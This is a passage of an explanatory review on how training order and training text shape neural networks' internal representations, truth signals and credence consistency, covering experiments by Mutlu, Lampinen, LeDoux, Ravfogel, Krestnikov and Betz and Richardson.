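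Training on A and then B leaves *w* at −2. The gradient of C's loss is 4*w*(*w*² − 1), which is −24 at that point. If each step moves *w* against the gradient by 0.05 times its size, the first step takes *w* to −0.8, the second takes it to about −0.86, and further steps bring it closer to −1. Training in the opposite order leaves *w* at +2, and the same steps with the signs reversed take it toward +1.

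| Order of the first two tasks | *w* before the last task | *w* after C, with loss (*w*² − 1)² | *w* after a linear last task, with loss (*w* − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| B, then A | +2 | +1 | +1 |

More training on C would not make the two networks converge. The gradient is zero at both solutions, and to get from one to the other, *w* would have to pass through 0, where the loss is 1. The networks perform identically on C but differently on the old tasks. The network that finished at −1 has a loss of 9 on task A and 1 on task B, and the other network has the reverse. If the last task is linear, its loss has only one lowest point, so both networks end at +1 regardless of the order in which they learned the earlier tasks.

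A large network can move in many more directions, so a low-loss path may connect two solutions, but training won't necessarily follow it. Mutlu cites two studies from 2018 that found such paths between separate solutions in real networks. If we give task C a second weight, *v*, and the loss (*w*² + *v*² − 1)², the two solutions lie on a circle of equally good ones, and moving along the circle never raises the loss. But the gradient is zero everywhere on the circle, so gradient descent stops at whichever point it reaches first.

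### How to compare the insides of two networks

Mutlu gave both networks a common last phase so that their most recent training would be the same. Networks that train on one task after another tend to lose the earlier one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Without the common phase, a network that had just trained on the digits 5 to 9 would differ from one that had just trained on 0 to 4 simply because of which digits each saw last.

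The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each network had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for small patterns, followed by a layer of 128 neurons and one output per digit. The layer sizes imply about 420,000 weights. In each early phase, the network made ten passes through the images of that phase's five digits. The common phase used 5,000 images of each of the ten digits. Mutlu trained 20 pairs of networks, each pair from its own random starting weights.

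Comparing the weights of two networks directly can mislead, because swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Researchers therefore often compare activations, using centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure whether inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. We run the same inputs through both networks and record one layer's activations in each. Within each network, we then score every pair of inputs by multiplying their activations neuron by neuron and adding up the products. CKA measures how closely the two resulting tables of scores match, from 0 for no match to 1 for tables that are proportional.

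In symbols, let *X* and *Y* hold the two networks' activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and shift every column so that its average is zero. Then

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose a layer has one neuron, and its activations for three images are 1, 0 and −1. A second network with −2, 0 and 2 gets a CKA of 1, because it spaces the images in the same way with the sign and scale changed. A third network with 2, −1 and −1 groups the last two images together. Its CKA with the first is (2 + 0 + 1)² / (2 × 6) = 0.75.

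CKA ignores changes of sign and scale, as well as rotations of the whole activation space. It would therefore score the two one-weight networks above as identical, because their activations differ only in sign. When CKA does show a difference between two networks, some inputs resemble each other more in one network's activations than in the other's.

Mutlu computed CKA at the second convolutional layer and the 128-neuron layer, using 200 test images of each digit. The "history score" is 1 minus the average of the two values, so zero would mean that reversing the training order left no difference that CKA can detect.

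### What the reversed pairs had in common

Mutlu counted a pair as matched in behaviour once both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this standard within the first 10,000 updates of the common phase. At that point, their average history score was 0.139 (range 0.103 to 0.212), and the two networks in a pair gave different answers for about 3% of images.

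The two networks may differ more in behaviour than the small accuracy gap suggests. They can disagree about an image only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. After 10,000 updates, the average error rates for the two orders were 1.40% and 1.52%, which add up to 2.92%, and the networks disagreed on 2.74% of images. If Mutlu measured error and disagreement on the same images, the two networks in a pair mostly got different images wrong and almost never gave the same wrong answer.

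Longer training did not shrink the internal difference. In a separate run with five pairs, the average history score was 0.153 after 10,000 common updates, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000. At 50,000 updates, the common phase had lasted about ten times as long as the two early phases together, assuming those phases used all the training images for their digits. The score rose in four of the five pairs, but the evidence for a rise is borderline (p = 0.060). Mutlu claims only that the difference did not fade over this period.

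To find out whether the two networks contained the same information, Mutlu froze their weights and trained a new linear classifier on the 128-neuron layer of each. With 500 labelled images per digit, the average gap in accuracy between the two classifiers was only 0.09 percentage points. With 50 images per digit, the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first led by 0.58 points (p = 0.027). With 25, they led by about 1 point, though chance could explain that gap (p = 0.056). Both networks therefore held the information needed to identify the digits, but it may have been slightly easier to learn from in the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first.

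Two networks can be alike in their behavior, in the information they make available, and in the geometry of that information. Mutlu's pairs were close in overall accuracy and in available information, but differed in geometry and in their answers on individual images. By itself, a difference in geometry matters least for questions about belief, because two networks could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions with different internal arrangements. It does mean that a probe trained on one network may fail on the other. The disagreements about individual images matter more, because if they concerned facts rather than digits, they would look like differences in belief.

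Two further experiments tested possible causes. In the original design, the early phases used different labels as well as different images, so the lasting difference might have come from training some outputs before others. To test this, Mutlu ran five pairs of networks in which one early phase used all ten digits upright and the other used the same digits rotated by 90 degrees. The two networks in each pair matched in accuracy, and the average history score was 0.162, so the effect does not depend on splitting the labels between phases.

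The other experiment changed the non-linear function between layers. The networks used ReLU, which, as the opening section explained, turns negative numbers into zero and can leave a unit stuck with no gradient. LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead, so some gradient always gets through. After 50,000 updates, the average history score was 0.155 with ReLU and 0.115 with LeakyReLU, and it was lower with LeakyReLU in all five pairs. This is weak support for the idea that stuck units help to preserve history. Neither paired test reached the usual significance threshold (p = 0.097 and 0.0625), and about three-quarters of the score remained with LeakyReLU. Mutlu had also lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, from 0.05 to 0.04 because LeakyReLU was unstable at the higher rate. The average score for ReLU was 0.190 at the old rate and 0.155 at the new one, so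 a modest change in step size may matter almost as much as the change of function.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that Mutlu reports no pairs that took the tasks in the same order but with the images shuffled differently within each phase. Such pairs might also have ended with a history score well above zero. Without them, we can't tell how much of the 0.139 came from reversing the tasks and how much would have followed from any small disturbance early in training. Both effects would be forms of path dependence, but only the first would show that task order itself matters.

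The scope is also narrow, since one author ran the experiments on one collection of simple images, with networks thousands of times smaller than a modern language model. The difference lasted for fifty thousand updates, which is a long time for such a network, but it could still disappear eventually. The result is best read as showing that networks can become equally accurate without becoming the same inside. It doesn't estimate how large the effect would be in a language model.

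### What a network learns first takes up more room

Mutlu's score shows that the reversed networks differed, but not how. An earlier study found one way that learning order changes a network's internal arrangement. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two unrelated facts about a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd or even. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new strings.

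They then measured how much of the variation in a late layer's activations each fact accounted for, by predicting the activations from the fact's value alone and comparing the prediction error with the total variation. The easy fact accounted for far more than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard fact.

The networks had learned the easy fact first, so either its ease or the learning order could have caused the gap. To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard fact until they mastered it before adding the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy fact still dominated. The remaining gap depended partly on what the researchers counted. A network can work out whether a sum is odd in many ways, and each leaves different intermediate results in the activations. When they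 counted every pattern of the four relevant digits instead of only the final odd-or-even answer, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard fact first but remained large in those that had learned both together. The gap therefore comes partly from learning order and partly from hard problems having more possible solutions.

The same tendency appeared in several kinds of network, including transformers, which language models use, but not in every case. One common training method eventually produced a slight bias towards the hard fact when used with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. One type of image network learned colour first but represented shape more strongly.

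The size of a representation is a poor guide to how much the network relies on it. When Lampinen and colleagues edited the activations, they could reverse the network's answer about either fact without affecting its answer about the other, so the network used both representations. Reversing the answer about the hard fact took a much smaller edit. A researcher who looked only at the largest patterns in the activations would see two clusters, defined entirely by the easy fact, and might conclude that the network had learned nothing else. Someone surveying a model's beliefs this way could likewise list only what the model had learned first or most easily.

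### Whether order can teach a network something by itself

A more radical claim is that the sequence of training examples can teach a network something that no single example contains. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, starts from a well-known fact about gradient descent, which is that each update changes the point at which the next gradient applies. If a network trains on example A and then on example B, the gradient for B is approximately

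∇*L*_B(*w*) − *η* · *H*_B · ∇*L*_A(*w*),

where *η* is the learning rate and *H*_B is the curvature of B's loss, meaning how fast its gradient changes as the weights change. The first term depends on B alone. The second exists only because A came before B.

Suppose the one-weight network starts at *w* = 0 with a learning rate of 0.05 and takes one step on task A, then one on task B. The gradient for A is −4, so *w* moves to 0.2. The gradient for B would have been 4 at the starting point, but at 0.2 it is 4.4. The extra 0.4 is the learning rate (0.05) times the curvature (2) times the size of A's gradient (4). The weight ends at −0.02, whereas in the opposite order it ends at +0.02. Normal training reshuffles the examples on every pass, so these small differences point in varying directions and largely cancel. LeDoux argues that they can add up if the same sequence repeats on every pass.

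Four copies of a small transformer were trained on modular addition, with numbers that wrap around at 9,973. They started from the same weights and trained on the same 300,000 sums, about 0.3% of all possible sums. The copies saw these sums equally often but in different orders.

| Sequence of the training sums | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, same on every pass | 99.5% after 487 passes |
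| Random, but same on every pass | 99.5% after 659 passes |
| Freshly shuffled on every pass | 0.30% after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted by the answer | 0.01%, the level of chance |

Networks can solve such sums by representing numbers as waves of various frequencies. In the network that was trained on the sums in blocks based on the number 99, the main frequency was 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded to the nearest whole number. The same frequency dominated with all six random seeds that LeDoux tried, although each seed gave the network different starting weights and a different sample of sums. No single sum contains information about the blocks, so the network seems to have learned this frequency from the order of the sums.

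If other researchers can reproduce this result, training history can do far more than rearrange what a network would have learned anyway. The freshly shuffled run, which provides the main contrast, used only one seed. The fixed random sequence succeeded with all six seeds, and the sorted sequence with five, stalling at 20 to 25% accuracy on the sixth. The task also suits the effect unusually well. LeDoux notes that almost any fixed sequence of such numbers contains wave-like patterns that help to solve the sums, which explains why a random sequence worked. On a smaller version of the task, with about a quarter of the possible sums in the training data, the freshly shuffled network succeeded too, and the fixed sequences were only about 20% faster. The effect also builds up over hundreds of passes through the same data, whereas a language model usually trains on most of its pretraining text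 only a few times. Whether order affects the facts that language models learn is therefore a separate question, which a later section covers.

### Sensitivity to order and the limits of prediction

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that sensitivity to training data and its order is one reason nobody fully understands how networks learn. They compare training to natural systems such as the weather, in which small changes can grow into large ones. Unlike weather scientists, who cannot measure the starting conditions exactly, researchers training a network have the starting weights, the data and the code, and can watch every update. They still cannot predict, even roughly, what a particular choice will do without running the training.

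One cited study, from 2009, trained a network to sort shapes into rectangles, ellipses and triangles, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving on to more varied shapes. The network's accuracy on new shapes depended on whether it started with the easier ones and on when it switched. In another study, changing a single training image too slightly for a person to see altered the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. This study changed the content of the data rather than its order, but it also shows that a network's predictions can depend on details of its training.

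The argument is convincing for fine details, such as which image a network will get wrong. It is less convincing as a general claim, because a system can be unpredictable in detail but regular overall. Nobody can forecast the weather on a given day next year, but winter will be colder than summer. Stein and Raidl leave open how much sensitivity to order limits general explanations of learning. They know of no study that has checked whether an explanation of how one network learns still holds when the order of its data changes.

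### Regularities in what networks learn first

Some regularities do exist across training runs. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) trained many copies of the same network with different starting weights and different random shuffles, and recorded which examples each copy got right after every pass through the data. Most examples were right in nearly all copies or wrong in nearly all. If the copies had learned independently, most examples would have been right in about half of them when average accuracy was 50%. As training went on, examples went from wrong to right in much the same order every time.

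Networks learned examples in a similar order across 27 large networks trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, and across 100 small networks trained on MNIST. The same was true of networks that sorted programming questions by topic, and of networks trained on different random portions of the same data. More powerful architectures first learned what the weaker ones had learned, then learned more. The pattern broke down on artificial images designed to break it, and on data with randomly assigned labels, which networks can only memorise. Hacohen and colleagues suggest that the pattern reflects how networks find structure in natural data. A different kind of learning algorithm learned the same examples in another order, so the pattern cannot be due only to some examples being easy for any learner.

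These results limit how much chance differences between ordinary training runs can matter. If the data has real structure, a network learns it in a similar order even when the examples are reshuffled. But these experiments used random shuffles, which spread every kind of example throughout training, while Mutlu withheld half the categories until later, so both findings can be true.

Their findings on mistakes are harder to reconcile. Hacohen and colleagues found that copies of a network tend to get the same examples wrong, including on MNIST, but judging by the averages in Mutlu's paper, reversed pairs shared hardly any mistakes. Reversing the phases may affect individual predictions in a way that shuffling does not. It is also possible that the disagreement rate and the accuracy came from different sets of images, which would make the comparison unsound. Testing pairs trained in the same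 phase order would help settle this too.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis and its critics

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even across different architectures and between models of images and models of text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. They suggested that it happens because all these networks are modelling the same world. If they are right, training history should affect networks' representations less as the networks improve.

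Their main evidence came from captioned photographs. For each photograph, they found its nearest neighbours in an image model's activations and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model's activations. They then counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity measures inflate the scores of larger models. Even unrelated sets of activations show some similarity by chance, and for measures such as CKA this grows with the number of neurons relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to score highly by luck. To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled which caption went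 with which photograph, measured the similarity that remained, and counted only similarity above that level. The rising trend in CKA then largely disappeared, but the trend in shared neighbours remained. They concluded that models are coming to agree about which things are close to one another, but not about the distances, a narrower claim that they named after Aristotle.

Their criticism of CKA does little to weaken Mutlu's result. Both networks in a pair are the same size, the comparison uses fixed layers, and there are 2,000 images for at most 128 neurons, so the similarity expected by chance is small. Any remaining chance similarity would make the networks look more alike than they are and the history score too low.

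Others have disputed what remains after the correction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nearest-neighbour comparisons are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, the paper compares models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects every item, so it covers the whole collection, but two models can share a tree without agreeing on the length of its links. More capable models shared more links, but this trend weakened steadily as the lengths were required to agree more closely. On this account, models converge on the structure of relations at every scale but mostly not on the distances.

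Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, doubt both conclusions. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and in their tests on image and text models, these links made up about 88% of the links two trees shared. So the supposedly global measure mostly repeats the local one. They also show that correcting the best match across many layers can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, the correction turned a rising CKA trend (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead, the direction of the CKA trend did not change. They regard global convergence as an open question.

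*Back into Plato's Cave*, as described by Shi and colleagues, found that the overlap between models' nearest neighbours falls sharply in much larger collections of items, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop at least partly to a change of scale. If the number of neighbours stays fixed, an item's nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, so the comparison depends on finer differences. This makes the test harder, and a low overlap does not mean that the agreement found in smaller collections was false.

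None of these studies contradicts the idea that training history has a lasting effect. The Platonic hypothesis describes a trend among models that differ in many ways at once, and models can become more alike on average while each still shows some effects of its own training. In Mutlu's experiment, the networks' overall agreement was high, with an average CKA of about 0.86 in the matched pairs. The evidence for convergence makes it unlikely that two well-trained models organise the same subject in completely unrelated ways, but it doesn't show that they will agree on a particular claim.

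It also does not show that similar representations lead to similar conclusions. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA between models was 0.875 in layers before the first one where a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in later layers. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from processing the same question, before the models go on to produce different answers.

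In a control from the same study, language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, higher than the 0.612 for trained ones. A shared architecture and shared inputs can therefore produce a high score without any shared knowledge, so the 0.86 for Mutlu's pairs cannot show how much the two networks learned in common. Interpreting it would require the CKA of the same networks before training and of pairs trained in the same order.

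## What models trained on artificial text show about truth and inconsistency

A commercial language model learns from trillions of words by many authors. If its activations separate true statements from false ones, or its answers conflict, it is hard to trace the cause to anything in the text. Some researchers therefore create the whole training text themselves. They know which statements are true and how often each one appears, and they can change one feature of the text and train again. These texts are far simpler than ordinary writing, so the experiments show how a network could come to track truth or contradict itself, but showing that large models work the same way requires further evidence.

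### Why a text predictor might track truth

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggested why separating true statements from false ones might help a model predict text. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than an encyclopedia to include the claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that has recognised the first claim as false can better predict the second.

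They checked the hypothesis on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled the events mentioned. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.1% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, so certain-false mentions do cluster. This is weak support for the hypothesis, though, because the labels apply to events and not to whole statements. An accurate article about a cancelled concert tour could mention many events that did not happen without containing any false statements.

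The main experiments don't depend on the news data, because Ravfogel and colleagues built the clustering into their own training text. Each example has four tokens, *x y x′ y′*, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo", where *x* and *x′* are subjects and *y* and *y′* are attributes. Every subject has one correct attribute, *g*(*x*). For each example, the computer flips a weighted coin, *T*, which makes both attributes correct with probability *ρ*. Otherwise, the computer draws both attributes at random from the full list. Nothing else distinguishes true examples from false ones, so a network cannot rely on style or topic.

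Suppose that a network has memorised every fact, that there are 512 attributes, and that 80% of the examples are true. If the network doesn't use *T*, its best prediction gives the correct attribute a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/512 and each of the others 0.2/512, for an average loss on the last token of about 2.52 bits. If it uses *T*, it has no loss on true examples, where the attribute is certain, and a loss of log₂ 512 = 9 bits on false examples, where all attributes are equally likely. Its average loss is then 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 bits, which is about 0.72 bits lower.

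As the list of attributes gets longer, the saving approaches the binary entropy of *ρ*,

*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂ (1 − *ρ*),

which measures how uncertain the coin flip is. It is 1 bit when half the examples are true, 0.72 when 80% are, and only 0.08 when 99% are. In that last case the network would still save more than 6 bits on every false example, but it would rarely meet one. The network can also work out *T* in time to use it. If *y* is not the attribute it has memorised for *x*, the example is false, and if *y* is that attribute, the example is almost certainly true.

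### How one layer can separate true from false

To find out how a network could do this, Ravfogel and colleagues studied a version simple enough that they could interpret its weights directly. It has one layer, and its attention gives equal weight to every token so far. Each subject and each attribute has its own slot in the activations. Training adjusts only one table of weights, which sets what each token adds to the slots.

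After training, the table had a regular pattern. "France" adds to the slot for its attribute, "Paris", and subtracts from its own. "Paris" adds to the slot for "France" and subtracts from its own, so the two tokens' contributions cancel when they appear together. "Rome" adds to "Italy" and subtracts from "Rome", so after "France Rome" nothing cancels and four slots stay nonzero. The next token, "Japan", adds to "Tokyo" after either pair.

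The network then divides all the numbers by their overall length, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Language models use this step, called normalisation, to keep activations at a steady scale. The table below shows the calculation for a simplified version in which every learned weight is 1. The position marker is a number that encodes the network's current position in the sequence.

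| | After "France Paris Japan" | After "France Rome Japan" |
|---|---|---|
| Filled slots | Tokyo +1, position marker +1 | Tokyo +1, position marker +1, Paris +1, Rome −1, Italy +1, France −1 |
| Length | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √6 ≈ 2.45 |
| Tokyo after normalisation | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Paris after normalisation | 0 | 0.41 |
| Position marker after normalisation | 0.71 | 0.41 |

After the true pair, "Tokyo" has a high score and no other word scores close to it. After the false pair, its score is lower and "Paris" ties with it, so the softmax spreads the probability more widely. The network gives its stored facts high probability when the preceding text agrees with them, and lower probability when it doesn't.

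The same step creates a truth direction. The position marker starts at 1 in both cases, but normalisation reduces it to 0.71 after a true pair and 0.41 after a false one, so a linear probe could separate them with a threshold of 0.55 on that number. Without normalisation, no linear probe could separate all the true pairs from the false ones in this network. "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" contain the same four tokens as "France Rome" and "Italy Paris", so their contributions add up to the same total. A linear probe would therefore give the two true pairs the same combined score as the two false pairs, but to separate them it would have to score both true pairs above the threshold and both false pairs below it.

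### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained every part of a one-layer network, including its attention, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes. Only 1% of the examples were false. As in the simplified version, a probe could separate true from false only after normalisation.

The network memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of 128 examples, and then completed over 99% of true examples correctly. At that point, it gave the memorised attribute almost as high a probability in false examples, where that attribute was usually wrong. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the network began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability after a false pair. This order makes sense because the network needs stored facts before it can compare anything with them.

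The truth signal took longer to appear when fewer training examples were false, but it still appeared when only one in a thousand was. When every example was true, it never appeared, apparently because the network's attention learned to ignore the opening pair. In the simplified version, where attention was fixed, the signal appeared even then. So two networks could have learned the same facts while only one had a truth signal, because the other had trained for less time or on no false examples.

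The two phases also appeared in small transformers of up to nine layers trained on English sentences. Each network learned one kind of fact, such as where people work, from pairs of sentences that were either both true or both false. Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition would require the truth signal for one kind of fact to work for another, but Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this.

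The experiment on a model trained on ordinary text used Pythia-6.9B, whose developers had published snapshots from throughout its training. Each test sentence followed statements that were either all true or all false. The experiment measured how often the model's top prediction for the final word was correct, how much more uncertain the model was after false statements, and how well a probe could tell the two contexts apart.

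| Training step | Correct final word | Extra uncertainty (entropy) after false statements | Probe score (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The phases overlap here, perhaps because new facts keep appearing in web text throughout training. But uncertainty after false statements kept growing after the model's recall of facts had largely levelled off, which fits the slower second phase. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation also creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up over many layers. They present the mechanism in their network as one possible source of a truth signal and expect large models to use others.

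Another prediction did hold in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. Putting two false sentences before a test sentence, rather than two true ones, cut the probability of the correct word by a factor of about 4.5. Probes separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. When the researchers shifted one layer's activations in the direction from the average for false sentences to the average for true ones, the probability of the correct word tended to rise, even after false sentences. The model therefore seems to use whatever this direction represents. A later section on truth directions in large models discusses whether that is truth.

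### What "true" means here

In the artificial text, the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that appears with it most often. If most sentences gave Sydney as Australia's capital, the same mechanism would treat "Canberra" as the mismatch. A network that works this way tracks whether a statement agrees with most of its training text, which is the kind of substitute for truth that Herrmann and Levinstein warned about.

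The falsehoods are also unusually easy to recognise, because the computer draws them at random and no particular one is common. Many real falsehoods are popular and fit together, as in a conspiracy theory or an outdated textbook. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested the effect of systematic errors by training small transformers on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one set of texts the errors were random, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

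Krestnikov measured preference by dividing the probability of the correct solution by the combined probability of that solution and every error the program could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. The largest of these models, with 86 million weights, scored 59.0% when the errors were random. When the errors followed a consistent rule, it scored 48.8%, and 49.3% on problems where both solutions were the same length. So it slightly favoured correct answers over random errors but had no preference between a correct system and a consistently false one.

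This is a preprint by a single author, and an earlier version measured such preferences in a misleading way, by comparing the correct solution with only one error at a time. If half the training solutions are correct and the rest are split evenly among four errors, a model that copies those frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each error 12.5%. The correct answer then wins every comparison, even though the model has no preference for the truth. When Krestnikov went from one false rule to two, the correct answer's win rate rose from 47% to 79%, but its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Krestnikov has withdrawn the conclusion based on the higher win rate.

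The newer result has exceptions too. Models with fewer than 86 million weights scored below 50% even when the errors were random, partly because they gave probability to answers that never occurred in the training text. The 86-million-weight model had a 55.6% preference for the correct answer under one false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. In larger models, with up to 3 billion weights, the correct answer's share fell from 55% to 43% when the model could learn which error went with which problem. The safest conclusion is that training a model to predict text does little to filter out falsehoods it can learn to predict.

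If errors like these were as common as the truth in Ravfogel and colleagues' text, a network could still learn that the errors belong together. It would then have two groups of mutually supporting statements, but nothing in the text would show which group was true.

### Contradictions that no author holds

When correct and consistently false solutions were equally common, Krestnikov's models gave them roughly equal probability. A model that follows the frequencies of its sources one claim at a time can end up with contradictions that none of those sources contain. Suppose one author accepts both *p* and *q*, a second accepts only *p*, and a third accepts only *q*. Each author is consistent, but a model that adopted the majority view on each claim would accept *p*, accept *q*, and reject "*p* and *q*".

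| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Author 2 | yes | no | no |
| Author 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Most members of a group can accept *p* and most can accept *q*, while most reject "*p* and *q*". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, suggested that language models encounter it during training.

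Their artificial language has no word for "and", so they produced the dilemma with rankings. It has 200 names and two relations, which we can read as "taller than" and "shorter than". Suppose one author ranks three people Ann, Bea, Cat from tallest to shortest, a second ranks them Bea, Cat, Ann, and a third ranks them Cat, Ann, Bea. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three authors hold that Ann is taller than Bea, two that Bea is taller than Cat, and two that Cat is taller than Ann.

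Betz and Richardson simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some names by height and wrote short texts containing only sentences they believed, often arranged as arguments ("Ann is taller than Bea, Bea is taller than Cat, Ann is taller than Cat"). For each society, Betz and Richardson trained a new network on 100,000 of its texts. To measure the network's credence that Ann is taller than Bea, they left a gap between the two names and recorded the probability the network gave to "taller than".

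These credences stayed close to the share of authors who agreed where more than two-thirds of the authors had expressed a view, with a typical gap of 0.10 to 0.15. The gap was much larger where few authors had expressed one, because the networks often gave confident answers to questions that nobody had addressed. Some networks had inconsistent credences in up to one in five of the sets of three statements that Betz and Richardson checked. Networks also tended to be less consistent when their authors' combined votes were less consistent, with a correlation of 0.54. Vote counting is therefore probably part of the explanation, but it leaves most of the variation between networks unexplained. A society whose authors disagree may also be harder to learn from.

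Whether credences count as inconsistent also depends on the rule used to judge them. Betz and Richardson used a rule from fuzzy logic, a system in which statements can be partly true. For three statements that cannot all be true, it requires the two lowest credences to sum to no more than 1. Credences of 2/3 in each of the statements about Ann, Bea and Cat break this rule. But they are coherent as probabilities, since someone who thinks each author is equally likely to have the right ranking would hold them. At most two of the three statements can be true, so probability theory allows their credences to sum to as much as 2, which these do. As long as every author takes a position on every statement, a model that copied the vote shares exactly would contradict itself only if we turned its credences into yes-or-no beliefs.

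Most of the networks, however, did not copy the votes exactly, and their credences were usually more extreme. If a network turns each 2/3 vote into a credence of 0.8, the three credences sum to 2.4, which is incoherent. A network that learns from a divided society and exaggerates the majority view can therefore be incoherent even when the individual authors and the averages of their views are coherent.

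### Training a model on its own conclusions

Betz and Richardson reduced the inconsistency by training each network further on text it had generated. At each step, the network continued a few sentences in which it had high credence. The program kept the sentences from the texts the network scored as most probable. It then hid the relation in each sentence and trained the network to fill it in. In networks trained on one group of societies, with 15 authors who often disagreed, the share of inconsistent sets fell from roughly 15% to under 4%. The same amount of extra training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement.

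The likely reason is that the networks had learned patterns of argument as well as individual claims. When a network continues from "Ann is taller than Bea" and "Bea is taller than Cat", it may write "Ann is taller than Cat" even if its credence in that sentence on its own is low. Training on the sentence then raises that credence. Betz and Richardson compare the process to reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting one's beliefs until they fit together. Where the networks' confidence fell at first, it later rose again, so they did not become consistent just by becoming unsure of everything. But these societies had no correct ranking, so the experiment could not show whether becoming more consistent would bring the networks' beliefs closer to the truth.

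In a further experiment in 2023, described in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson tested credences directly against the rules of probability. The 60 networks they tested were not coherent after ordinary training on consistent texts. Further training on text they had written themselves, mixed with some of the original text, made the networks more coherent by most measures but not all. The claim that suitably trained models hold "probabilistically coherent and logically consistent degrees of belief" therefore needs some qualification.

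The clearest improvement was on the multiplication rule. If a network has a credence of 0.6 in *A*, 0.4 in *B*, and 0.5 in *B* given *A*, the rule requires a credence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 that both are true, and therefore 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 in *A* given *B*. The networks often broke this rule before self-training and came much closer to following it afterwards. They also became less sensitive to the order of two premises, which should make no difference.

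The networks' credences in a claim and its negation summed to about 1 from the start, as they should, but it was almost impossible for them not to. In this language, "Ann is shorter than Bea" is the negation of "Ann is taller than Bea", and the researchers read both credences from the network's prediction for the same gap. The two probabilities therefore sum to 1 unless the network gives some probability to a token that is not a relation. The test is more informative in natural language, where a negation is a different sentence, and the second section described truth probes that failed it.

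Even after self-training, two weaknesses remained. When premises logically imply a conclusion, a network's credence in the conclusion given those premises should be 1, but it was often much lower. Betz and Richardson point out that this happened mainly with conclusions the network had considered almost certainly false, and that the premises nearly always raised its credence. So the networks responded to logical support, but their credences were still incoherent, because the true premises of a valid argument guarantee its conclusion, however unlikely it seemed before. The networks also did badly at judging a sentence they had just read, perhaps only because the training texts hardly ever repeated themselves.

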